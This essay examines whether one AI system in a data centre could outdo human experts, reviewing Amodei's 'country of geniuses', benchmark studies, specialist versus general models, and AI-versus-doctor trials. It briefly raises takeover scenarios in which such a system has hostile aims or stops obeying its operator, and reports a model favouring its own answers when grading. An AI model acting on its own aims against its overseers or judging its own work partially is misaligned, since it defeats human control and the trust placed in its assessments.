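# Could a single AI system in one data centre outperform human experts in medicine, military command and other fields?

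## The claim and the premises it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies sell general-purpose systems that answer medical questions, write software and draft contracts. Some people who build these systems expect that a single one will soon surpass the best human specialists in most fields. Software is easy to copy, so the owner of such a system could run a very large number of copies in one data centre and set them to work on medicine, weapons design, military planning or anything else that people do mainly by thinking. The owner would then have more expertise available than any state or company has ever employed, and would be correspondingly powerful.

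The best-known version of the claim comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who calls such a system a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The phrase combines a claim about skill with a claim about power, and the claim about power depends on many more premises.

### Models, instances and data centres

In AI, a model is a trained neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often many billions of them. During training, engineers feed the network huge quantities of text, images or practice problems, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the output. Inference is running the trained model. Language models read and write in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word.

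An instance is one running copy of a model, working on one task. Two instances of the same model share the same weights and therefore the same abilities, but one may be reading a chest scan while the other repairs a payroll program, and no information passes between them unless somebody connects them. A data centre is a building full of computer chips, with the power and cooling they need, and a large one runs many instances at once. AI differs most from human expertise in how easily it can be copied. A developer needs only free chips to run a second instance, while a hospital that wants a second heart surgeon has to wait many years for somebody to train one.

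Engineers call an instance an "agent" when it has tools and a goal and works through many steps by itself. The Business Times' *Forget six fingers. AI's bigger story is quantity* reports that in September 2026 one laboratory set roughly 10,000 agents to work on a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. The agents produced a proof in under four days, but specialists were still arguing over it when the article appeared.

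### The country of geniuses, 2024 to 2026

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists six properties of what he calls powerful AI. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It has every interface a remote worker would have, including text, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access, and uses them more skilfully than the most capable humans. It can carry out tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware used to train it can run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. These instances can work separately on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups tuned for particular jobs.

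In a footnote, Amodei defines "intelligence" as a general ability to solve problems, and he leaves aside the dispute in cognitive science over whether any such single ability exists. In another, he bases the speed figure on the models of 2024, which read a page in a couple of seconds and wrote one in perhaps twenty. He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, or take much longer. The essay was mostly about benefits, above all in health, where the country of geniuses would do the research. One of its five subjects was peace and governance, and Amodei already discussed the danger that authoritarian governments would use powerful AI to watch and repress their citizens.

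In a statement on the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, Anthropic predicted that AI's capabilities would be like those of a new country of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated the six properties in January 2026 and added a population. He asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, who materialise somewhere in the world around 2027. The reader is to play the national security adviser of a major state. For every cognitive action that the adviser's side can take, the new country can take ten. Amodei would have the adviser worry about five things:

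- The country may have hostile aims of its own.
- Terrorists may find a way to use some of its inhabitants.
- A dictator or a rogue company may control it and use it to seize power.
- Even peaceful competition from it may cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth.
- The sheer speed of change may destabilise everything else.

Later in the essay, Amodei says he finds it hard to see how other countries could defend themselves if one country's armed forces owned the whole population of geniuses and the others had no equivalent. He also describes the same system advising a government on diplomacy, military strategy and economic policy, and calls it a "virtual Bismarck" after the Prussian chancellor.

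Amodei introduced the figure of 50 million with "Imagine, say", but later reports stated it more firmly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*, reported the essay under a headline saying that every AI cluster will have that much brainpower. A cluster is a group of interconnected computers that train or run AI. By March, Fortune (2026) was citing this as Anthropic's warning about each cluster. As a supposition, the number conveys size well enough; Hagens (2026), in *A Country of Geniuses*, points out that it slightly exceeds the population of Spain. But whether a real cluster could run that many instances depends on chips and power.

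Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) supposes 100 million geniuses, twice the earlier number. It assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence work and general science, and leaves the rest for other things. It says that a nation with powerful AI facing a nation without it, or one only three years behind, could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. It also doubts that either governments or companies can safely be fully entrusted with such capability. The later essays keep the 2024 definition and add a headcount and a division of labour.

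Amodei is less sure of the date than the phrase suggests. He told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world was "increasingly close", according to Hindustan Times' *Country of geniuses in the data centre* (2026). That month, The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* quoted him as saying that Anthropic does not buy far more computing capacity because a company that spent trillions expecting the geniuses in mid-2027 would go bankrupt if they came in mid-2028.

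Sam Altman, chief executive of the rival company OpenAI, has made a broadly similar claim. He told the New Delhi summit that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could lie inside data centres than outside them. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) records the remark along with his warning against centralising the technology. Altman and Amodei both sell the technology they describe, and Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a positioning statement by a chief executive who deplores a gold rush he is helping to lead. Their commercial interest has no bearing on whether the claim is true, but it is a reason to check the claim against evidence from people with less at stake.

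### What counts as one system

A single system is a set of instances under one operator's control. The instances can be of one model or of several models joined by one program, and the operator is whoever decides what they run and what they may do. Control is a better test of "one system" than the number of models, because Amodei allows that powerful AI might consist of several interacting models.

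Suppose that thousands of hospitals rent instances of one model, all running on the developer's machines. Each hospital chooses its own questions and cannot direct another's instances, but the developer can retrain the model, limit what it will answer, or cut off every hospital in an afternoon. This makes it a single system from the developer's side, even if contracts and laws restrain what the developer does with it, and a hired service for each hospital. If the developer then publishes the weights, making it an open-weight model, and every hospital runs a copy on its own hardware, the medical skill stays the same, but there are now thousands of systems because nobody can redirect or withdraw them all.

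The other awkward case is a program that calls several companies' models. It might send scans to one, code to another and scheduling to a third, then assemble the answers. One operator sets the task and collects the result, so this too is a single system, although its parts may run in data centres on different continents. The operator has weak control over it, since any of the suppliers can stop selling. Roughly similar programs exist at small scale within one company's range of models. *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (geohot, 2026), a programmer's blog post, describes using Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to direct a group of instances of Opus, another Anthropic model, while they built a server.

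### Four grades of outperforming

"AI outperforms doctors" can mean very different things. The weakest version is that a model beats the average practitioner on a test, for example by scoring above the mean mark of practising physicians in a licensing examination. It is harder to beat the best specialists on a test, for example by diagnosing rare heart conditions from written case notes more accurately than leading cardiologists with the same notes. In both cases somebody has already framed the problem and knows how to mark the answer.

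Getting better results than experts in practice is a different achievement from scoring higher on exams. The Business Times reports that AI rewrote a half-million-line programming tool in a new language in 11 days. The tool's creator had estimated that this would take three expert engineers a year. Comparison with an estimate is weaker evidence than a trial would be, but this example does involve practical work.

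An AI system reaches the top grade when it does the whole job unaided. A physician's whole job runs from the first complaint to the last follow-up, and includes noticing when the patient's main problem is not the one they came about. Mathematics shows how far a system can fall short of this grade even when it contributes to a major result. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported in November 2026 that AI systems had helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture. If the report is correct, the systems helped to prove something that no human specialist had been able to prove. But the article adds that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and work out what the results mean.

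Amodei's definition asks for the top grade, in most fields at once.

### The six premises

None of the essays sets the argument out step by step. Put in order, it needs six premises.

1. Breadth: one model can match the best specialists in many fields.
2. Practice: superiority on tests carries over to real work.
3. Capacity: one site can run enough instances to do that work at scale.
4. Reach: the instances get the information, the access and the authority that the work requires.
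5. Sufficiency: expert intelligence is what limits results, so that more of it yields much more output.
6. Exclusivity: nobody else has an equal system.

The conclusion is that the operator holds outsized power, or that the system itself does if it stops obeying the operator. The extreme case is the "decisive advantage" that geohot fears, where somebody believes they can wipe out everyone else. He thinks this is unlikely but possible. Milder forms would also count, such as a company whose terms no government is in a position to refuse.

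The premises about breadth and practice are enough to establish that one AI system could outperform human experts. The other four premises extend this to a claim about how much work the system could do and how much power would result. A reader can consistently accept the first claim and reject the second.

Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes breadth, practice, capacity and much of reach, so a reader who supposes that powerful AI exists has already accepted most of the argument. That leaves sufficiency and exclusivity, and he qualifies both. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) accuses the industry of tacitly assuming that intelligence is all you need, but Amodei wrote in 2024 that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and that other factors would limit what it could do. He presents exclusivity in his January 2026 essay as a condition, the "if"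 in the case of the single army.

The six premises are not independent of one another. Amodei worries that whoever leads in powerful AI can use each generation to design the next, and so pull further ahead. If that happened, breadth and capacity would help bring about exclusivity. Each premise can also hold in one field and fail in another, so the argument might work for software but not for surgery.

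### What is left if one premise fails

If no single system were expert across many fields, there would be narrower systems, perhaps one that excelled at breaking into computer networks and another at designing drugs. An operator who owned the best system in each field could connect them with one program, and most of the original claim would still hold. If different operators owned them, each operator would be strong in its own field and would have to bargain with the others.

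If the system's ability does not carry over to practice, it would excel only at exams. People would still consult it, and the advantage would go to those who could tell which of its answers would work on a hospital ward or in a military campaign.

A shortage of computing capacity would limit some uses far more than others. Treating a nation's patients takes a great many instances at once, but a head of state needs only one instance as skilled in statecraft as Bismarck. An operator with a few hundred expert instances would have to ration them, but could assign them to the questions where a good answer matters most.

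If the AI system had no reach outside the data centre, it could still prove theorems, write software and design weapons on paper, which need little beyond reading and reasoning. It could not treat a patient whose records it could not open or move a brigade that did not take its orders, and the people who grant access would keep a large share of the power.

Similarly, if sufficiency fails because experiments, factories or trained workers set the limit, the operator gains less from each extra instance, and the owners of those scarce resources also gain. The Business Times puts this strongly, saying that whoever owns the last physical step can veto the thousand intellectual steps before it.

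The claim about skill does not depend on exclusivity, the premise that only one state or company has such a system. AI might surpass every living specialist while several states and companies each had a system that could do so, but then no one of them would dominate the others. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview of February 2026, Patel asked Amodei why China and America could not both have a country of geniuses. Amodei, who had granted in January that competing powers might hold each other in check, replied that each could still turn its system on its own population, who would have nothing comparable to defend themselves with.

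## Whether one model can be expert in many fields

Somebody who wants to be both a cardiologist and a tax lawyer has to train twice, because little of what they learn for one job is useful in the other. A large neural network gains some ability in almost every field that people write about from a single course of training. The breadth premise is the stronger claim that one model can match the best specialists in many fields, and researchers disagree about whether general models are the right way to achieve this.

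### How one network acquires many skills

Most of a model's breadth comes from pre-training, the first stage of training. The network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the real next token more probable. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens. Predicting hospital letters well requires learning which drugs go with which diagnoses, and predicting court rulings well requires learning how judges use precedent. Nobody has to label the text or plan a syllabus. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) opposes general-purpose AI as a goal, but credits this kind of learning with the rise of modern language models.

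All of this text passes through one network, so learning in one field can help in another, which researchers call transfer. For example, exponential decay describes both how a drug leaves the bloodstream and how a radioactive isotope decays, so a network that has learned the mathematics from physics texts can reuse it in pharmacology. Transfer can also be negative. Goldfeder and colleagues explain that tasks with a common structure tend to help each other, but unrelated tasks may compete for the network's capacity or require opposite changes to its weights.

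Developers then train the model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. Some resulting habits, such as splitting a problem into parts and checking each one, are useful in any profession. But the method needs a quick and reliable way to mark attempts, such as running tests on code. This is harder to find for military strategy, which may take years to judge. Eric Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) says that AI companies have largely concentrated on abilities they can evaluate and use themselves, notably software development. This is one reason to expect uneven results across fields.

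Tools and retrieval give a model expertise that its weights don't contain. An instance can search a database, read the current treatment guideline and run a statistics program before it answers. Drexler's example is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

Many large models also use a design called mixture of experts, in which the "experts" are blocks of weights within a layer. For each token, a small component called a router scores the blocks and sends the token through the few that score highest, so the network can have a great many weights while using only a fraction of them at a time. The router chooses again for every token at every such layer, so a single sentence about kidney disease may pass through dozens of combinations of blocks. Engineers don't assign subjects to the blocks. The division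 of work develops during training, and there is no reason for it to follow the boundaries between professions, so an engineer couldn't extract a separate cardiology model. The design does let different inputs use different weights, which may reduce competition between tasks.

### Evidence that abilities rise together

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Most benchmarks cover a narrow range and stop being informative once the leading models score near 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines 41 of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score.

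The method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles the one examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. Every model has a capability *C* and every benchmark has a difficulty *D* on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope *a*, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope were 0.1, a model 20 points above the difficulty should score about 88%, and one 20 points below it about 12%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. No model has to take every test. If one model took benchmarks A and B, and another took B and C, their scores on B put all three benchmarks on the same scale.

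According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, Epoch also rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero and uses each model's best result on each benchmark. It fixes the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150.

The index can't by itself prove that models have a general ability, because its formula has only one *C* for each model and counts any unevenness as error. Comparing the benchmarks directly gives better evidence. Epoch AI ranked models on each test and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It also reports medians of 0.79 and 0.68 for tests in the same category and tests in different ones, but which figure is which differs between its summary and its methods note. Either way, a model's rank in mathematics is a fairly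 good guide to its rank in coding.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how few independent dimensions can account for AI models' benchmark scores. It finds one large dimension and a borderline second one, which it calls "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. The other dimensions are no larger than random data would produce.

Some of this agreement is due to the wide range of the models' ages. Epoch points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Benchmarks that cover only recent models might disagree more. The correlations also show only how models rank against one another. The best model at both chemistry and spatial reasoning might surpass most chemists at chemistry but do worse than a child at spatial reasoning. The breadth premise requires a model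 to perform well enough by human standards in each field, which a correlation between models can't establish.

### Uneven profiles

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) uses a similar kind of equation but gives each model eight capabilities instead of one. The researchers assembled 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks and had two language models rate, from 0 to 5, how much each question demanded of 18 mental abilities. They dropped two abilities on which the ratings disagreed and merged the others into eight groups. They then estimated how much of each ability a system has from the questions it got right and wrong. In their equation, a weakness in one required ability counts for more than a strength in another.

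They profiled six systems, three of them Google Gemini models and three of them small or older OpenAI models. The averages were as follows.

| Ability | Correct answers on questions that need it | Estimated capability (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Social understanding | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Integrating and controlling information | 58.8% | 3.70 |
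| Memory for events | 56.0% | 3.23 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 57.3% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 56.8% | 1.22 |
| Keeping track of unseen objects | 45.8% | 0.29 |

All six systems had similar strengths and weaknesses, and scores varied more between abilities than between systems. This is compatible with Epoch's findings, because if every ability improves with each new model, different tests will rank the models similarly even if planning stays far behind knowledge.

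I would be careful with the size of the gaps, however.

The percentages of correct answers are fairly close together, so most of the spread in the right-hand column depends on the equation and the ratings of demand. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that a given level of one ability is equivalent to the same level of another. No people took the test, so the profiles can't show whether any system beats a specialist.

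The weaknesses may also be temporary. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six, scored 4.25 on planning against 2.37 for the runner-up, although it was still weak at instrumental reasoning and tracking objects. The questions were mostly text and the systems had no tools. Prunty and colleagues note that a program that monitors the background state of a task could track objects for a model that can't. But an operator couldn't fix these weaknesses just by combining the six systems, since they all share them.

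### The case for specialised systems

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, think that generality is the wrong goal. They argue that even human intelligence is specialised. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human chess player ever, yet programs on ordinary computers play far better. Goldfeder and colleagues instead propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at any task they do and to perform useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns.

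Drexler argued in 2019 that general AI could take the form of many coordinated services. He expects large models to become coordinators that delegate to smaller specialists. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose a similar arrangement, called expert orchestration, in *Beyond Monoliths*. "Judge" models assess what other models do well, and a router sends each query to the most suitable one. This router chooses between whole models, unlike the router inside a mixture of experts. Most of the paper's authors work at Martian, a company that sells model routing.

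These works combine arguments about capacity, cost and data, which have different implications for the breadth premise.

The capacity argument is that a network of a given size does better if all of it is devoted to one field. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, by which no learning method works best for every problem, and AlphaFold, which was built to predict protein structures and greatly improved on earlier methods. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) offers some direct support. At 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, medically trained models beat general models of the same size on every clinical reasoning test in the paper.

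But the theorem covers all conceivable problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, and human professions involve only a small, related set of problems. Developers can also make a general model bigger. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a general system might match a specialist if it specialises internally, for instance by routing. And the breadth premise only requires a model to match the best human specialists. A general model could be much worse than AlphaFold at predicting protein structures and still be better than any biologist working unaided, just as a mediocre chess program can beat a grandmaster.

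Drexler reasons that the computing needed to train a model is proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, and that the best number of tokens grows in step with the weights, so a model ten times as large needs a hundred times as much computing to train. The computing budget for one model of 500 billion weights could therefore train 100 models of 50 billion. Together, the smaller models would have ten times as many weights as the large one, and each would need less computing to run. However, each would have to learn language and basic reasoning again, and Drexler acknowledges that preparing data and evaluating each specialist takes experts' time. He also acknowledges that training one model on everything has worked unexpectedly well.

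Quirke and colleagues cite FrugalGPT, a system that tries one model at a time and stops when an answer scores well enough. It cut costs by a factor of up to 2.4 at similar quality. Cost greatly affects how many instances an operator can afford, but a high cost doesn't prevent a model from being expert.

One argument for specialist models is that much professional knowledge never reaches the public internet. Hospitals hold patient records and engineering firms hold records of failed designs, and a specialist model trained on these could have knowledge that no general model has. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark built on clinical text, found that most medical models did worse than general ones. It attributes this partly to their outdated base models and partly to training on published biomedical literature instead of patient records. Training a specialist on text that was probably already in a general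 model's training data may bring little advantage. Private records might bring more, but their owner could also give a general model access to them, through further training or retrieval. Data owners therefore have bargaining power, but whether one model could use all their data remains an open question.

### General models against OpenEvidence

Quirke and colleagues claim that specialised systems consistently beat general ones in high-stakes or knowledge-intensive fields. Two recent studies tested this claim in medicine and reached opposite results.

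*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with two reference tools for clinicians: OpenEvidence, a language model trained on medical literature, and UpToDate Expert AI. *Nature Medicine* published the study in June 2026, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the general models. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini answered 97.4% of medical licensing questions correctly, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, while the clinical tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

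The peer reviewers were not satisfied with benchmarks alone. One wrote in the journal's *Peer Review File* that the first version had "fundamental flaws", though its basic observation might be right. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that reviewers worried about contamination, meaning that the benchmark answers might have been in the general models' training data. The researchers responded by adding 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians from a group of 12 rated each answer for correctness, completeness, clarity and safety, without knowing which system had written it. The general models again did better. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026), adds that the clinical tools did about as well as the AI summaries in Google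 Search.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, citing the contamination problem and alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and that it had refused. UpToDate objected that the study had a small sample and no rigorous standard for a correct answer, and that others could not reproduce it. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by the results and had disclosed their interests as the journal required. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who took no part in the study, told Spichak that the physicians' ratings probably favoured general models because these write more fluently. She and another outside expert still found the physician questions the most compelling part of the study.

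Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, then found OpenEvidence ahead of three general models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. In their study, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence. They judged answers within their own specialties, again without knowing which system had written each one. The main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT −21.1. Ties were common. For example, OpenEvidence beat GPT on accuracy in 45.0% of their comparisons and lost in 14.7%. Its biggest overall lead, +38.8, was for the quality of its sources.

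This study has problems too. The questions came from OpenEvidence's users, and the company sent out the surveys and paid the physicians. About half the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts, and its lead was smaller among those who didn't. Answer length also affected the ratings, since every system led on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT's answers were usually shorter. But OpenEvidence also led on questions taken from HealthBench, though its lead on accuracy was smaller there, at 14.1 points. That casts some doubt on the earlier study, in which a panel of AI models had marked the HealthBench answers. When Feng and colleagues had AI models repeat their physicians' comparisons, the models usually picked the same winner but ranked the other systems quite differently, with GPT-5.5 notably favouring its own answers.

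Models that also write software and draft contracts came out ahead in one study and often tied with a product built for physicians in the other. These results count against the claim that specialised systems consistently win. However, neither study isolates the effect of specialisation, because the products also differ in their underlying models, their training, their access to sources and the way they present answers. Neither study shows how the systems compare with doctors. Feng and colleagues conclude that customising a system for its users brings real gains, but that general models could still serve similar purposes.

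### Whether a team of specialists is one system

Some doctors already use both kinds. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical research and education centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general model. An operator could automate the choice of model across hundreds of fields. The result would still count as a single system if the operator controlled all the models, and it would satisfy the breadth premise more easily because no model would need to be expert in more than one field.

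Drexler thinks the phrase "an AI system" is misleading for such collections, because their parts keep changing. He also warns that a model specialised in coordination could direct enormous AI resources while having minimal capabilities of its own. Quirke and colleagues hope that orchestration will spread power among many small developers, but they acknowledge the objection that orchestration might become centralised.

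A coordinator still needs enough breadth to recognise what kind of problem it has been given and whether the specialist's answer is any good. Quirke and colleagues report that the quality of a router that tries models in turn depends heavily on its judge. Problems that cross fields are harder still. An outbreak of disease at an army base involves medicine, logistics and law, and a coordinator that identifies only the medical question won't consult the other specialists.

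A varied team may have an advantage in research. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that groups whose members approach a problem differently search more widely and are slower to settle on a wrong answer. Their example is the peptic ulcer, which most researchers blamed on stomach acid for decades while a few dissenters continued to support the correct bacterial explanation. Thousands of instances of one model might all favour the same explanation, unless the operator finds a way to make them differ.

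Specialist models are also easier for other people to build. Drexler expects cardiologists to make cardiology models and materials scientists to make materials models, often with modest resources. An operator who relies on such models has to buy, rent or copy them, and rivals may be able to do the same. Using a team of specialist models instead of one broad model therefore makes it more plausible that a system could be expert in many fields, but less plausible that only one operator would have such a system.

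## Whether AI outperforms doctors

The practice premise is that an AI system that outperforms experts on tests will also outperform them in real work. Medicine is a good field in which to check this, because since 2024 researchers have published many direct comparisons of AI systems with doctors.

A doctor's work has at least seven parts: taking a history, making a diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment, managing chronic illness, carrying out physical procedures and counselling patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, a clinician's article in Sensible Medicine, describes how these parts overlap, since a doctor also has to win trust and cope with uncertainty while gathering the facts.

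Researchers have studied diagnosis the most, because written cases with known answers are easy to reuse and mark. Several large simulations cover history-taking and the choice of tests. Less research covers treatment, and the work on long-term care is limited to a handful of conditions such as diabetes. The comparisons exclude surgery and childbirth because current robots can't manage either unaided.

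### Taking a history

Doctors can misjudge a case if they leave out a question at the start. Google tested how well the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a language model adapted for medical conversation, questions patients. Actors played the patients in 159 scenarios from several specialties, and typed their answers once to AMIE and once to one of 20 primary care physicians. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), other physicians who assessed the conversations rated AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, against 50% for the primary care physicians. The figures for reviewing symptoms across the body's systems were 88% and 35%, and for taking the medical history 85% and 50%.

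Typing suits a language model better than a doctor, who normally hears the patient's voice and sees how they walk. A model can produce a long, complete message in seconds, while a doctor who types slowly may have to leave out questions. The actors also worked from a script, so they knew which facts mattered and had no reason to hide them.

Ordinary people got much less out of chatbots. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 British adults short descriptions of a medical problem and asked them to name a likely condition and decide where to seek help, for example from a family doctor or an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level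 of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. They left out details that mattered and did not always recognise the right suggestion.

No doctors took part, so the trial can't show that a doctor would have learned more from the same people, although doctors are trained to do this. The chatbots were already old when the results appeared, and they were general models that mostly relied on the user to explain, whereas Google had trained AMIE to lead an interview. Even so, the drop of about 60 percentage points in naming the condition directly measures how much medical skill can be lost between a written test and a conversation.

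### Diagnosis and the choice of tests

In most tests of diagnostic skill, the diagnostician sees the whole case at once. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), all at Microsoft, revealed information only on request. They used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes difficult cases for teaching. The diagnostician starts with two or three sentences about the patient and may then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

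A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals only what the diagnostician asks for. If the file lacks a requested result, the gatekeeper invents one that fits the case, because people in early trials could infer from the reply "not available" that they were on the wrong track. Another model marks the final answer from 1 to 5, and a mark of 4 or more counts as correct. The diagnostician is also charged $300 per visit plus the price of each test.

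Microsoft's own entrant, the Diagnostic Orchestrator, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one picks tests to distinguish between them, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests, and one checks the others' work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The orchestrator, running on the same model, asked the patient about hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

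| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 generalist physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Orchestrator with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Orchestrator with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, described this as more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. The 21 physicians had a median of 12 years' experience, but all were generalists, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals. They attempted only the 56 most recent cases, and the best of them got 41% right. The AI systems did slightly better on those cases than on the full set. Microsoft barred the physicians from using search engines, AI or any other outside source because the published answers are online.

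Microsoft relaxed that last condition in a second study, which *Science* published in October 2026. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the generalists could now use textbooks and the internet. The orchestrator, this time running on GPT-5, scored 83.2% on the 304 journal cases and the physicians scored 36.1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 records of patients admitted by an emergency department, the orchestrator scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. SMARTmania's *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla*, a Czech report, gives the physicians' score without reference works as 22%. Access to books and the internet therefore closed 14 points of a 61-point gap, less than a quarter of it.

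The choice of cases probably explains more of the gap. Journals publish cases because they are unusual, so a physician who reasons from how common diseases are in a clinic will do badly on a set full of rare ones. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that their cases include no patients who are healthy or have trivial complaints, so they could not measure how often the orchestrator would find disease in people who have none. Physicians did better on the emergency records, which are closer to ordinary practice, and the gap narrowed to about 34 points.

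Both sets also depend on earlier work by doctors. The correct answer in each case is the diagnosis a hospital team eventually reached after examining the patient and running tests. The orchestrator beat a generalist working alone for a few minutes (11.8 on average in the 2025 study), but it could not have beaten the hospital team, because answers were marked against that team's diagnosis.

Other groups have also found that AI outperforms doctors, but by smaller margins. In April 2026, *Science* published a study of o1, an older OpenAI model, that included real emergency cases. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) says that o1 consistently outperformed physicians, and recommends using such models for second opinions until prospective studies confirm the result. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors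 at diagnosing* (2026) notes that o1 worked from text alone, while clinicians can also use images, sounds and the patient's manner.

Seampoint's *The AI-Beats-Doctors Study Didn't Measure ER Medicine*, a blog post critical of the press coverage, highlights two results from the paper that are less favourable to o1. o1 was no better than GPT-4, senior physicians or trainees at spotting the diagnoses that are dangerous to miss. It did better than physicians on a set of landmark cases that had never been public, so no model could have memorised them, but the p-values for its lead were between 0.055 and 0.076. If o1 and the physicians were equally good, chance would produce a lead that large about five to eight times in a hundred. The result narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, so it is only weak evidence that o1 is better, though it doesn't suggest that the two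 are equally good.

Models may also be worse at the middle stages of diagnosis than at the end. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested several models on successive stages of a case. The models were accurate on the final diagnosis but poorer at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms so far. Doctors use that list to decide what to test for and what to rule out urgently. Michigan Public describes weakness at differential diagnosis as a fault of earlier models, so the sources may disagree partly because the researchers tested different models.

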